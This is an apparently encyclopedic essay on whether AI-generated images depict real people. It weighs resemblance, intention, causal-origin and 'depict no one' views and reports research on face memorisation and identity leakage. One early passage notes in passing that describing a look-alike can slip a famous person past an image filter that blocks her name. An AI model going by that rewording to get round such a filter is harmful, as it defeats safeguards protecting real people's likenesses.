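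Deliberate fakes cause more trouble for the definitions based on Grice. Suppose someone slips a fake still of the senator into a folder of real security footage. The faker wants people to believe it because they think a camera recorded it, and doesn't want them to suspect that anyone was trying to tell them anything. This resembles the case of the bloodstained handkerchief, so on Blumson's definition the fake apparently doesn't depict the senator. Blumson could compare it to the tunnel door and call it a disguise, but unlike the door, the fake clearly depicts somebody. Wollheim's bison story gives a better answer, at least without the extra requirement that viewers be able to work out the intention. People see the senator in the image, as the faker intended.

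### This person, or someone who looks like this

A user can intend to show a particular person or only a type of person, and the prompt may not reveal which. Suppose two users both ask for "a woman of about sixty with cropped white hair, round glasses and a gap between her front teeth". The first is illustrating a short story and will accept anybody who fits. The second is describing a neighbour, because the model couldn't produce her likeness from her name. If both get the same picture and it looks like the neighbour, the intention view implies that it depicts her in the second user's case but no particular person in the first's.

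We can tell these intentions apart by asking what would count as a failure. The person illustrating the story can complain that a detail is wrong, such as square glasses. Only the person with a neighbour in mind can object that the face isn't hers even though it matches every word of the prompt.

A name in the prompt doesn't establish whether the user means to depict that person. "Someone who looks like Marilyn Monroe" might be a request for a Monroe impersonator in a nightclub scene, or it might be a way of getting Monroe herself past a filter that blocks her name. A user can also mean a particular person without knowing who that person is, as when someone asks for "the present mayor of Lyon", and the picture can get that person's face wrong.

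Applying the intention view therefore takes more than the words of the prompt. A user's purpose may show up in the rest of the conversation, in which results they reject, or in what they do with the image afterwards, but sometimes there will be no evidence of it. Defenders of the view can reply that there may still be a fact about whom the image depicts, even when it is hard to find out. *Defining Depiction* makes the same distinction about paintings. People may learn what Leonardo intended by looking at the Mona Lisa, but his intention could still be what makes it a picture of Lisa.

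### Whose intention counts?

The person who has the idea for a painting usually also makes the marks. A generated image involves a company that built the model, a person who writes the prompt, software that makes the marks, and possibly someone else who posts the result.

The most natural choice for the maker is the user who wrote the prompt. This user didn't make a single mark, but that need not rule them out, since Blumson accepts the intentions of a curator who exhibits a painting, a chemist who develops a photograph, or a film crew acting as a group.

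Blumson also discusses the Greek painter Apelles, who couldn't get the lather on a horse's mouth right, flung his sponge at the painting in frustration and produced the effect he wanted. Apelles didn't throw the sponge in order to paint lather, but Blumson holds that the painting depicts lather because Apelles saw the result and chose not to remove it. A user who generates four pictures of a politician, deletes three and keeps the one with the best likeness is doing something similar. On this account, the user's choice among the results matters as much as the prompt.

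The developer is a candidate for the relevant maker because of an old problem about cameras. Abell imagines that her cat knocks a camera off the table and the camera photographs the stove. Neither she nor the cat intended to take a picture, but the photograph seems to depict the stove. Abell and Hopkins both appeal to the camera's designers, who intended it to produce pictures of whatever was in front of the lens. Abell gives the same explanation for a photograph that Heinrich Hoffmann took of a Munich crowd in 1914. Hoffmann meant to show a crowd, but Hitler later discovered that he was in it.

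Abell concedes that the designers' intentions do not refer to any particular object. This isn't much of a problem for a camera, because the position of the lens determines which object the photograph depicts. But a generator has no lens, and its developer presumably intends something like "show what the prompt asks for". If the prompt names a politician, the developer's intention only repeats the user's. If the prompt doesn't specify a person, the developer's intention doesn't pick anyone out either.

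The model is the least likely candidate. If it only removes noise from an image, it is hardly more capable of intending anything than Putnam's ant. Some newer systems, however, can reason about a request before making the picture. If such a system received a request for a famous pop star and wrote one singer's name into its own instructions, that step would play the same role as an illustrator's choice of whom to draw. Whether it would be an intention depends on what an intention is, which Blumson deliberately leaves open.

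### Naming an image afterwards

The person who posts an image can also supply an intention. If someone posts the café image under the name of the woman it happens to resemble, they intend people to see her in it, and people can. Blumson thinks that if driftwood washed up by chance in the shape of a sentence warning of a tsunami, someone could use it to warn others by leaving it in place. Similarly, the person who posts the image can make it depict the woman without changing it.

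Under Terrone's distinction between images and pictures, the posted copy and the copy in the original user's folder can be two pictures that share one image, like the portraits of the twins. The posted copy depicts the woman, while the original user's copy still depicts nobody in particular. This is an advantage over the pure resemblance view, on which the original user's copy already depicted the woman and the posting only drew attention to that.

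Terrone goes further and argues that a whole community can change whom a picture is of. He discusses Newall's thought experiment in which painters let a popular vote decide what their pictures show. Newall thought no actual culture had abandoned makers' intentions in this way, because pictures would become much less useful. Terrone replies that something like a vote does happen when reliable information about the maker is no longer available. For example, scholars have argued over whether a pair of shoes in a van Gogh painting belonged to a peasant or to van Gogh himself. For Terrone, the standard for what a picture shows depends at any time on what the community knows and on its members' attitudes.

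Generated images lose this information quickly, since people copy them without the prompt. Suppose thousands of people believe that a generated picture of a shoplifter shows a certain teacher, whom it somewhat resembles. If nobody can trace the user who made it, Terrone's account seems to allow these people's shared belief to make it a picture of the teacher. Wollheim would say they are making the mistake he made when he saw Charles Laughton in the portrait of Henry VIII. Wollheim's answer seems better here, because the teacher should be able to say "that isn't me" and be right, however many people disagree.

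### The unknown name

A user might type a neighbour's name and get an invented face that looks nothing like her. If intending to depict someone were enough, the image would depict the neighbour. Wollheim would disagree, because nobody can see her in it. Abell would too, since she holds that someone who sets out to draw an elm but produces something that looks like an oak has not made a picture of an elm.

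Requiring success seems right in most cases of this kind. If a user who wanted Marx typed "karl marks" and got the jar of ointment, nobody would call the jar a picture of Marx. The scruffy man in glasses is hardly a better candidate. Hyman's theory is more compatible with the opposite answer, because he holds that intention normally settles whom a picture is of, and his rule about shapes doesn't require a portrait of Tolstoy to resemble Tolstoy.

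The case is harder if the user has never seen the neighbour. A new tenant might know only the name on the letterbox and accept the invented face as a reasonable guess. This is closer to the wanted poster drawn by misinformed police, which Blumson still counts as a picture of the criminal. He uses the poster as a counterexample to Abell's requirement that a picture resemble its subject in at least one relevant respect. Sculptors have made busts of Homer without knowing what he looked like, and people accept them as busts of Homer.

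The case that the poster depicts the man is still stronger than the case that the tenant's image depicts the neighbour. The police drew the man as they believed he looked, even though they were wrong. The tenant had no beliefs about the neighbour's face and supplied only a name. The model filled in the details based on what a person with that name might look like.

The invented face could happen to match the neighbour exactly. Intention and resemblance would then both be present, but Blumson also requires the intention to cause the result in the right sort of way. A footballer who trips, so that the ball bounces off him into the goal, hasn't scored in the way he intended. On this reasoning, the image doesn't depict the neighbour when it first appears. It comes to depict her if the user then recognises her in it and keeps it for that reason, just as the painting depicted lather once Apelles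 decided to leave it alone.

### The unnamed singer

The singer's image looks like a picture of a particular person, but the user asked only for "a famous pop star", so nobody intended to depict that person. Masotti (2026) argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard, and doubts that revised versions of the standard do better.

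Defenders can point out that most users will recognise the singer too, and that users who then decide to keep or share the picture as one of her intend it to show her. But a user who doesn't follow pop music might print the picture on a party invitation and learn who it is only from the guests. It would be odd if the picture started to depict the singer when the first guest recognised her and the user decided to keep it.

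They might also say that asking for a *famous* pop star is asking for a real one, so the user intended to get somebody who exists. But a user can want a real star without wanting this singer in particular. If someone asks a picture library for "any famous pop star" and receives a photograph of this singer, the photograph is of her, but it was already of her before the request.

The most consistent reply is that the image doesn't depict the singer. Blumson says this about a dropped Polaroid camera that photographs someone's foot and develops a print nobody ever sees. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but he allows that the photograph *naturally* represents the foot, as a footprint does. Likewise, the singer's face in the generated image could be a trace of the photographs from which the model learned it. The fans would then be right to connect the face with her, although strictly speaking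 nobody had made a picture of her.

This reply at least distinguishes the singer from the double in the café, whose face left no trace in the model and whom no one had in mind. Blumson holds that without an intention or a causal connection, there are no grounds for saying that anything represents anything. The difficulty is that typing the singer's name could have produced exactly the same picture, which would then have depicted her. And if the face is a trace of her when nobody had her in mind, no one's intention can explain why, so the connection between her photographs and the image must explain it.

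## The view that causal origin decides

Suppose a wedding photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell who is in it. If the bride's uncle was standing in front of the camera, it is still a photograph of him. His exact double, who spent the day in another country, wouldn't be in the photograph even if it were perfectly sharp. On the causal view, images in general likewise depict the person whose appearance led to them, whether through a lens, a series of copies or a model's training data.

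People already rely on causal origin when they use pictures as evidence. If a shop's security camera records a thief who looks just like two brothers, the police try to find out which brother was in the shop, rather than conclude that the footage shows both. The photographer's purpose doesn't settle whom a picture shows either, since Hitler was in Hoffmann's picture of the Munich crowd whether or not Hoffmann had noticed him.

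### Kaplan on what a picture is "of"

The philosopher David Kaplan gave the classic statement of this view in *Quantifying In* (1968). The paper is mainly about what connects a person's beliefs to the individual they are about, and Kaplan used pictures to explain his answer. He distinguished a picture's *descriptive content*, the features that make it resemble somebody, from its *genetic character*, the chain of events that produced it. He thought that whom a picture is of depends entirely on its genetic character.

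Kaplan gave two conditions for a picture to be of a person, though he did not attempt a full definition. The person must "serve significantly in the causal chain" that leads to the picture, and must also "serve as object for the picture". He added the second condition because painters are significant causes of everything they paint, but their landscapes are not pictures of them.

He then described several ways in which a picture can originate from a person without resembling him. Of two recent photographs of Kaplan, one looked like the entertainer Steve Allen and the other looked like nothing at all, but both were of Kaplan. If witnesses describe a criminal to a police artist, the drawing is of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. Kaplan also imagined a photograph of Julius Caesar that was photocopied and televised to a monastery. A monk there drew a copy, which others kept copying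 for centuries. However distorted the last copy was, Kaplan would call it a picture of Caesar. A trick photograph that puts one man's head on another man's body is of both men.

The example from Kaplan most relevant to image generators is an artist who builds a face by combining features according to how common they are. The artist may correctly predict that the face will look like somebody, but Kaplan says it still won't be a picture of anyone, because the person it happens to resemble has "no special causal efficacy" in producing it. The case of the double in the café is very similar. The model learned what women's faces tend to look like from photographs of other women, and the double's face happens to fit that pattern.

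Kaplan called a sharp, full-length picture more *vivid* than one of a cloaked man lurking in shadow, but he thought the extra detail made it no more likely to be of someone. The same is true of the detail in the generated "old fisherman".

The police artist example shows that the causal chain can run through words. This matters for the two users who typed the same description, one to get a picture of a neighbour and the other to illustrate a short story. The neighbour's appearance shaped the first user's prompt, which shaped the picture, so Kaplan would presumably say that the picture is of her, even if the face came out wrong. The second user's description did not come from any real woman's appearance. The causal view and the intention view can therefore lead to the same conclusions about these two users, but on the causal view the conclusions depend on where the description came from rather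 than on what the user wanted.

### Information and its source

Lopes's definition of a picture also makes history important, because it requires a picture to carry information that can identify its source. Terrone (2021), in *Seeing-in and Singling Out*, explains how Schier and Lopes combine history with appearance. For Schier, a picture's history connects viewers to the person, and its appearance lets them pick that person out by recognition. Lopes compares showing someone a picture with pointing and saying "this".

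The philosopher John Zeimbekis objected that looking at a picture can't do what pointing does. A photograph of one identical twin might equally be of the other, and viewers who don't know its history can't tell which twin they should be thinking about. He concluded that a picture's history alone settles who is in it, and that its appearance only adds a description. Terrone replies that both play a part. A photograph's history establishes that the camera recorded the scene from one place at one time. Given that, viewers can single people out by looking, just as they can single out the players in a live broadcast from Wimbledon.

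Generated images don't fit this reply very well. The unnamed singer's picture has no camera position or moment of exposure, because the model learned her face from many photographs taken on different days. But Terrone accepts that some pictures show particular individuals without placing them anywhere, such as paintings of saints gathered around the Virgin. If the singer's image depicts her, it does so in this looser way, without showing any occasion in her life. Likewise, the generated image of the senator in handcuffs can depict the real senator even though there was never an arrest.

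### Walton on seeing through photographs

In 1984 another American philosopher, Kendall Walton, made the bolder claim that photographs are *transparent*, meaning that people who look at a photograph of someone actually see that person. Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, quote his remark that "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves" in photographs of them.

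Walton's reason was that how a photograph looks depends on how its subject looked, whatever the photographer believed. If your great-grandmother had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different. A careful painting might have looked different too, but only because the painter would have noticed the smile. A painter who wrongly believed that she was smiling would have painted a smile, whereas a camera would still have recorded the frown.

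Critics reply that in ordinary seeing, people learn where things are in relation to themselves. Someone who sees a coffee cup knows that it is in front of them, but someone who looks at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln doesn't learn where Lincoln is in relation to them. This may well show that looking at a photograph isn't literally seeing its subject, but it doesn't threaten the causal view of depiction, which requires only that the photograph depend on its subject.

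A different objection, from Edwin Martin, does affect the causal view. Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs* describes Martin's point that footprints and seismograph traces also have mechanical causes, as do photographs so out of focus that they show nothing. Nobody sees an earthquake in the seismograph's wavy line. Similarly, if the wedding photograph were a uniform grey smear, it would be odd to call it a picture of the uncle, although light from his suit helped to produce it. The causal view therefore needs a small qualification about appearance. Viewers must be able to see *someone* in the image before its origin can settle who it is, though they needn't be able to recognise the person.

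### Does training data supply the chain?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus asked whether Walton's argument extends to generated images. In a September 2022 blog post, Magnus tentatively suggested that a photograph is *of* Karl Marx and a painted portrait is *about* him, while a generated image merely resembles him, because the program has none of the painter's intentions. Magnus was unhappy with this answer. In a second post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, Magnus wrote that teaching Walton's essay to a philosophy class had brought up a part of it overlooked in the first post. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus 2023) develops the new answer at length.

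Magnus asked a version of Stable Diffusion for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and kept the first result. The face was roughly Lincoln's. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's appearance had no effect on it. Neither did the engineers' beliefs about Lincoln, since they contributed knowledge of algorithms and data. But if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the image would have been different, because the photographs in the training data would have been different.

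This chain is more complicated than a camera's, and nobody could match each pixel to a point on Lincoln's face. Magnus doesn't think this breaks the connection to Lincoln, since photographs of photographs stay connected to the original subject. When *McClure's Magazine* published an early portrait of Lincoln in the 1890s, for example, readers saw a printed reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype. By Walton's test of mechanical dependence, then, the generated image of Lincoln belongs with photographs rather than paintings.

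Magnus finds this conclusion hard to rebut but doesn't accept it, citing a second condition of Walton's, which concerns the mistakes people are likely to make. Walton imagined a machine that detects light and prints a written description of the scene. No one's beliefs affect the description, but reading it isn't seeing the scene. A reader might confuse a house with a hearse because the words look alike, while someone looking at a house is more likely to confuse it with a barn. Image generators are open to both kinds of error. When Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture did not look much like Lincoln, though the hat was a closer match. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

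That conclusion is about seeing, and Magnus says explicitly that it doesn't rest on any general account of depiction. The argument about Lincoln's nose matters more than the one about spelling when the question is whom an image depicts. A misspelt name can prevent Lincoln's face from appearing in the image, but if it does appear, its shape still derives from his actual face. Spelling is also irrelevant to the singer's case, because nobody typed the singer's name.

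Magnus also admits that the training data probably included paintings of Lincoln, so some of the dependence ran through artists' beliefs. This is a problem for Walton's notion of transparency but not for Kaplan's account, which covers portraits as well as photographs. There are no photographs of George Washington, so a generator can only have learned his face from artists' depictions and copies of them. On Kaplan's account, its pictures can still be of Washington.

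### Names and faces travel differently

Language models raise a similar question about names. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that when such a model writes "Barack Obama", the name refers to the same man as when people write it. The argument builds on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other physicists.

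Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that training can do the same job. On this view, the intention is needed only to keep later uses of the name in line with earlier ones, and training does that by making the model use words as its training texts use them. A random letter generator that happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher" would have no such link to Kripke.

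Part of this carries over to images. Training also keeps a generator's faces in line with the photographs it learned from, whether or not anyone intends it. Koch's random letter generator resembles the double in the café because the result has the right form but no connection with the individual.

However, unlike a face, a name can pass along a chain with almost no information attached. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Obama from a conspiracy theorist who tells her that he wasn't born in the United States. This claim is false and is all she has heard about him, yet she can now talk about him and ask who he is. An image generator in Martha's position would have to invent a face. This happens in the case of the unknown name, where the name in the prompt refers to the neighbour because the user was already using it for her, but nothing about her appearance reaches the picture. Koch's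 argument can therefore help to establish whom a prompt is about, but not whom the image depicts.

Koch also discusses a rival account of names that is easier to adapt to faces. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the *dominant causal source* of the information people associate with it. The equivalent rule for images would be that an image depicts whoever is the dominant source of the face it shows. The politician and the singer clearly qualify, but the neighbour and the woman in the café don't.

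### A counterfactual test

We still need a way to tell whether someone is the source of a face. The most direct method would be to train the same model twice, once with all the photographs of that person and once without them. Both versions would then receive the same prompt many times, and a face-comparison program would measure how closely the results resembled the person. The contribution of the photographs would be

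*contribution = S(with) − S(without)*

where *S(with)* is the average similarity to the person when the training data include their photographs, and *S(without)* is the average when they don't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that faces generated for "a famous pop star" score 0.50 for similarity to one singer, but only 0.20 when the model is trained without her photographs. Her photographs account for the difference of 0.30. Someone with a very common sort of face might also score 0.50, but still score 0.49 without their photographs, a difference of only 0.01. For the woman in the café, the difference is zero however good the match, because the model was never trained on photographs of her.

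This test measures a model's tendencies and can't show what caused a single picture, because generation starts from random noise and a retrained model would turn the same noise into a different picture. For one particular image, the nearest equivalent is to ask how often a model trained without the singer's photographs would produce a face this close to hers. If it would almost never do so, her photographs very probably explain the likeness.

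The formula also fails when two sources can replace each other. Suppose Anna and Beth, the identical twins, are both famous and the model learned the same face from both. If the developer removes Anna's photographs, Beth's still produce the face, so Anna's contribution is close to zero, and by the same reasoning so is Beth's. Taken literally, the test implies that the face came from neither twin. Philosophers have long known that defining causes by what would have happened without them has this weakness. The practical remedy is to remove both sets of photographs together, but then the test can't show which twin the image is of. A celebrity with many professional impersonators raises a milder version of the problem.

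Researchers rarely run the test because it is expensive. Verma and colleagues estimate that the ideal retraining for one person with 100,000 available pictures would have cost them about $10 million. The test also requires the complete training data, which is not available for closed models, and a way to find every picture of the person in it, including those whose captions don't mention them.

### What researchers have measured instead

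Verma and colleagues estimated an *imitation threshold* of a few hundred pictures. This matters for the causal view because it suggests that being in the training data is not enough. Someone with three photographs among two billion training images has contributed something to the model, but removing those photographs would probably make no visible difference to anything it produces.

The researchers also distinguish imitation, in which the person is recognisable in new pictures, from *memorisation*, in which a model reproduces a particular training image. To keep memorised pictures out of their results, they wrote prompts that differed from the training captions. Only one of their five prompts for faces and styles appeared among the 2.3 billion captions they checked, and it appeared three times.

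Memorisation is the easiest case for the causal view, since a near-copy of a photograph depicts the person in it for the same reason a photocopy does. Earlier research found that duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, so a model might reproduce a single photograph of a private person almost unchanged if it appears on hundreds of websites, even if the model couldn't show that person from another angle.

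More recent measurements come from generators built to produce synthetic faces, so that developers can train face-recognition software without using photographs of real people. If the faces turn out to belong to real people, the data have *identity leakage*. Claims about leakage are often disputed. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of such datasets, notes that the creators of Vec2Face reported an overlap of only 0.4% and discarded the faces concerned, while another study argued that the method had failed to create new identities.

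Researchers usually look for leakage by counting how many synthetic faces closely match a real one. This measures *S(with)* but ignores *S(without)*, which is why Borsukiewicz and colleagues kept finding matches with people whose photographs the generator had never used. They proposed a better measure, *Scaled Overlap*, which uses the ordinary likeness between strangers as a baseline. Each draw measures how similar a random synthetic face is to the closest real face, and how similar a random real face is to the closest face of a *different* real person. Scaled Overlap is the percentage of draws in which the synthetic face has the closer match. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and a higher score suggests copying.

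By this measure, which averaged the results of five face-recognition programs, three of the nine synthetic collections (CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet) leaked. The leakage was worst in CemiFace, where it came mainly from the way the developers steered the generator towards a particular face. They did this with a face-recognition program trained on millions of photographs of real people. A person's appearance can therefore reach a generated face through a second program, and anyone who checks only the generator's training pictures could miss it.

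The same study's figures allow a rough comparison between generators that learned from a given set of photographs and generators that didn't, although the study wasn't designed for this. Six of the nine generators learned from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 real faces, and three did not. The table shows how many of their synthetic faces matched somebody in FFHQ, averaged across the five programs.

| Did the generator learn from FFHQ? | Synthetic faces that matched someone in FFHQ |
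|---|---|
| Yes, and from no other collection (three generators) | 63–77% |
| Yes, along with other collections (three generators) | 26–42% |
| No (three generators) | 23–25% |

Nearly a quarter of the faces matched somebody by coincidence, and the proportion was much higher when FFHQ was the generator's only source, as the causal view would lead us to expect. But the same comparison gives the opposite result for the celebrity collection CelebA. The two generators trained on it matched it 9% and 12% of the time, compared with 14% to 38% for the seven not trained on it. Those two were also trained on millions of other photographs, and the nine generators differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than retraining a single generator would provide.

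### Millions of ancestors

A common objection to the causal view is that everyone in the training data is part of the causal origin of every generated face. If causal origin decides whom an image depicts, then either the image of the woman in the café depicts millions of people, or its origin doesn't single out anyone.

Kaplan's word "significantly" is the start of an answer. Every picture has many causes. A wedding photograph depends on the lens designer and on the cousin who asked everyone to move to the left, but it isn't a picture of either of them. The test is whether the face would have been different if one particular person had looked different. The face of the woman in the café depends on many people's photographs but not much on any one person's, so it would probably look much the same if any one woman's photographs were removed from the training data. Without the singer's photographs,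 however, the model could no longer produce the singer's face, except by luck.

This answer works only if the photographs of one person count together. Removing a single picture of the singer would make no difference either, because hundreds of others would remain.

There are harder cases between the singer and the crowd. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that most of the synthetic images they studied drew on several real identities rather than one. If a face combines two actors, Kaplan's trick photograph suggests that it is a picture of both. If it owes a fifth of its features to each of five people, it is unclear whether any of them contributed "significantly", and the rule about a dominant source implies that it depicts none of them. The causal view has to accept some borderline cases, but so does the view that recognisability decides, because it is often just as unclear whether a face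 is recognisable.

### The view applied to three cases

The case of the unnamed singer supports this view best. The picture depicts her from the moment it appears, so the fans who recognise her are right, whether or not the user follows pop music. If another user types her name and gets an identical picture, that picture depicts her too, because the face came from the same photographs. The intention view had to treat these two pictures differently.

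On this view, the image also clearly isn't of the double in the café. Her friends' mistake is understandable, like identifying the wrong brother in the security footage. The drawback is that nobody can check this by looking at the image.

Someone who dislikes the woman might still post the image under her name. The causal view may still apply even though the face hasn't changed, because Kaplan applied his account to individual copies of a picture, and the posted copy has a new history. The person who posted it chose it because they knew her face, and would have chosen a different image if she had looked different. Her appearance did not shape the face, but it explains why this face is circulating with her name on it. A causal theorist could reasonably count her as a significant cause of the posted picture, though this is debatable.

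The borrowed pose is a more awkward case for the causal view. The stranger's photograph had a large effect on the finished image, and Kaplan's examples of Caesar and the police drawing show that he didn't think a picture had to resemble the person it depicts. A simple version of the causal view therefore implies that the image is of the stranger, which is hard to believe when nobody could ever connect them with it.

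One way to avoid this result is to require that the image preserve enough of the person's appearance to identify them, as Lopes's definition suggests. But that would also exclude the blurred photograph of the uncle, which was the best reason for adopting the causal view.

The rule about the dominant source handles these cases better. Blurring removed most of the information about the uncle's face but added none about anyone else's, so he is still the only source of what remains. In the borrowed pose, the stranger supplied the posture, but the face came from what the model had learned about other people, so the image doesn't depict the stranger. The answer could change if the software kept the stranger's body and replaced only the head. That would be much closer to Kaplan's trick photograph, which was of both the man who supplied the body and the man who supplied the head.

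The birthday card made for Beth from a photograph of Anna is difficult for every version of the rule. Anna is plainly the dominant source of the face, so the card should depict Anna, but the sender and everyone at the party will say that it shows Beth. Paintings of saints raise the same problem, and Kaplan seems to accept that a painting is of whoever modelled for it. A causal theorist could say that the card is *of* Anna and merely stands for Beth, as an actor stands for a character. Or they could say that Anna was never the card's "object" in Kaplan's sense, but the obvious reason for saying so is that the sender was using Anna's face to show somebody else, which appeals to the sender's intention.

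## The view that generated images depict no one, and mixed views

Each of the three views has a consequence that is hard to accept. The resemblance view implies that the café image depicts a stranger, the intention view implies that a picture doesn't depict the unnamed singer even though every fan sees her in it, and the causal view implies that Beth's birthday card depicts Anna. One response is that no theory could work, because generated images don't depict anyone. Another is that each view is partly right and we should combine them.

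### Masotti's three routes

Masotti starts from the *intentional standard of correctness*, the claim that a picture depicts something only if its maker had a relevant intention about that thing appearing in it. The claim makes intention necessary for depiction, but not sufficient. A counterexample would therefore have to depict someone its maker never meant to show. Among the five test cases, the unnamed singer is the obvious candidate. The double in the café is another only for people who already think the image depicts her. The neighbour whose name produces an invented face isn't a counterexample, because the user meant to show them and the picture didn't depict them.

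Masotti argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the standard, which leaves philosophers three options. They could adopt a theory of depiction that doesn't rely on intention, find a different theory that does, or conclude that these images depict nothing, a view Masotti calls *depictive eliminativism*.

Masotti finds none of these routes satisfactory. Theories that don't appeal to intention already had problems, and generated images add serious counterexamples. The double in the café is a counterexample to the resemblance view, and the borrowed pose is one to a simple causal view. Masotti also considers several ways to repair the intentional theory and doubts that they are plausible. For example, appealing to the developer's intention or to the user's later choice didn't work in the case of the singer.

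Eliminativism avoids the troubling counterexamples because, if generated images depict no one, they can't depict the wrong person. Masotti objects that the view has counterintuitive implications, including for our ethical practices. How serious that objection is depends partly on how strong the case for eliminativism is.

### Evoking someone without depicting them

There is a fairly good argument that the first test case does not depict the politician. This seems perverse, since the user typed a name and got the right face. The argument begins with how little anyone can learn from a face alone.

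As Zeimbekis's example of a twin's photograph showed, viewers can't tell which individual a picture is of just by looking at it. Gregory argues in *Pictures, Propositions, and Predicates* that pictures characteristically convey predicative content. The predicate "has grey hair and a crooked nose" makes a claim about somebody only when a subject is added. Similarly, a picture characterises things as looking a certain way, and it can become part of a complete claim when combined with something else, such as a name.

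Neither philosopher concludes that ordinary portraits are of nobody. For Zeimbekis, a picture's history connects it to a particular person. Anyone who denies that generated images depict people therefore has to show that these images lack the right kind of history.

Magnus gave a reason to think that generated images depict no one in the blog post *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022). The post includes an old photograph of Marx, in the form of something like a digital scan of a print of a reproduction. At each stage, somebody decided to preserve the image of Marx. Magnus made the last such decision by cropping the picture around the face and not the jacket. The image that Midjourney made from Marx's name did not come from a similar series of decisions, and Magnus writes that it "evokes him without invoking him".

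Defenders of the causal view can reply that the generated face would have been different if Marx had looked different. But a picture can carry information about someone without depicting them. Newall's example is the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling, which Michelangelo based on drawings of a male model. The painted prophetess probably preserves something of the man's build, and in principle we could trace it back to him. Newall thinks it would still be absurd to say that the ceiling depicts him. Similarly, the singer's photographs could explain the generated face without making it a picture of her.

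This is the best argument that generated images depict no one, but the comparison isn't perfect. Michelangelo was painting somebody else, which is a good reason to say the painting doesn't depict his model. That reason doesn't apply to the singer, because the image with her face isn't of anybody else.

The user's role complicates the claim that generated images depict no one. A reader named Evan commented under the post that the person who writes the prompt does the invoking. Evan argued that this person narrows down what the picture could be about and then chooses from the results, much as a fashion photographer directs a model and picks the best shot. Magnus replied that this was a matter of degree, and was more comfortable calling the user's contribution artistic when there were more rounds of choosing. Magnus also told another reader that if there is any "aboutness", "it's provided at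 the edges by human language and intention".

That concession leaves little of the denial. A user who asks for a politician by name and keeps the best of twenty results has supplied plenty of language and intention. If that can be enough for depiction, the denial turns into the intention view, and the only pictures that depict no one are those that nobody meant to be of anyone. To keep the two views separate, defenders of the denial have to claim that no amount of prompting and choosing is ever enough. It is hard to see why that would be true, when Apelles could paint a horse's lather by throwing a sponge and deciding to leave the mark.

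Edited photographs are also a problem for the strict version. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of their sister and asks for a bluer sky, and the software redraws the whole picture but leaves her face almost unchanged. The denier must either say that the picture is no longer of her or explain how much of a face the software has to invent before the picture is of nobody.

A generated image can show a real senator in an arrest that never happened because, as Terrone argues, which world a scene belongs to is a separate question from who is in it. The fact that the scene never took place is therefore a worse argument for the view that generated images depict no one.

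### What the denial costs

Many rules about generated images forbid pictures *of* real people. If no generated image is of anyone, none breaks these rules as written. This view also seems to imply that victims are confused. A woman whose colleagues have used a generator to put her face on a naked body will say that they made a picture of her, and she would object to being told otherwise.

The denier can reply that we don't need the word "depict" to describe what the colleagues did. They took her photograph without asking, used it to make an image in which people would recognise her, and passed it around to humiliate her. A forged signature isn't the victim's signature, but this doesn't excuse the forger. Lawmakers could also avoid the word "depict" by forbidding images that people would take to show a real person.

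This reply works well when the wrong consists of deceiving people or misusing a photograph, but less well when every copy is labelled as generated. Nobody is deceived then, and the woman will still object, partly because the naked figure is supposed to be her. The denier could say that the image invites people to think of her that way. That seems true, but it replaces "depicts her" with "invites people to think of her", and the same disagreements arise about the new phrase. People can still disagree about whether the café image invites people to think of the double, if only her friends would ever make the connection, and whether the party invitation invites people to think of the singer, if the host had never heard of her.

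So people who hold that generated images depict no one can probably still condemn the colleagues. The weakness of their view is that it is meant to avoid the dispute about whom an image depicts, but they then need another phrase for the same connection between image and person.

### Where the four views disagree

The table shows whether the more plausible versions of each view count the image as depicting the person in question. For causal origin, the table uses the rule that an image depicts the dominant source of the face.

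| Case | Resemblance | Intention | Causal origin | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The named politician | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2. The unknown name | no | no, because the intention failed | no | no |
| 3. The double in the café | yes | no | no | no |
| 4. The unnamed singer | yes | no, unless someone adopts the image as a picture of her | yes | no |
| 5. The borrowed pose | no | no | no | no |

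The views lead to the same conclusions about the neighbour and the stranger whose pose was borrowed, but only with extra assumptions. The intention view gets the neighbour right only if an intention has to succeed, and the causal view needs the face to matter more than the posture to get the stranger right.

In the politician's case, only the view that generated images depict no one implies that the image does not depict the politician. This view assumes that neither a user's request nor a model's training can connect a picture to an individual in the way that a painter or a camera can. In the café case, only the resemblance view implies that the image depicts a real person, because it assumes that looking like someone is enough for an image to depict them.

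Two of the four views imply that the picture depicts the singer, and two imply that it doesn't. The resemblance and causal views both count it as a picture of her, but for different reasons, so their agreement is partly coincidence. If a picture happened to look like a singer who had never been photographed, it would depict her on the resemblance view but not on the causal view. The causal view assumes that what a model learned from her photographs can be enough to connect her to the picture, while the intention view assumes that someone has to intend the picture to be of her.

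Causal origin probably comes closest to what most people would say about these five cases. Its worst problem is a sixth case, Beth's card, where the sender's intention seems to override the source of the face. This is a reason to look for a theory that uses both causal origin and intention.

### Newall's single rule

Newall accepts the intention view for handmade pictures and the causal view for photographs. Newall derives both from the rule that the standard of correctness depends on what a picture's method of manufacture can reliably convey about its subject.

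Newall imagines a doctor who must make a diagnosis from either photographs or drawings, when neither the photographer nor the artist has any medical training. We would clearly choose the photographs, because a camera records a symptom whether or not anybody noticed it, while an artist may leave it out or add a shadow that looks like a symptom. Drawings reliably convey only what their makers intended, so only what the maker intended counts as correct in a drawing.

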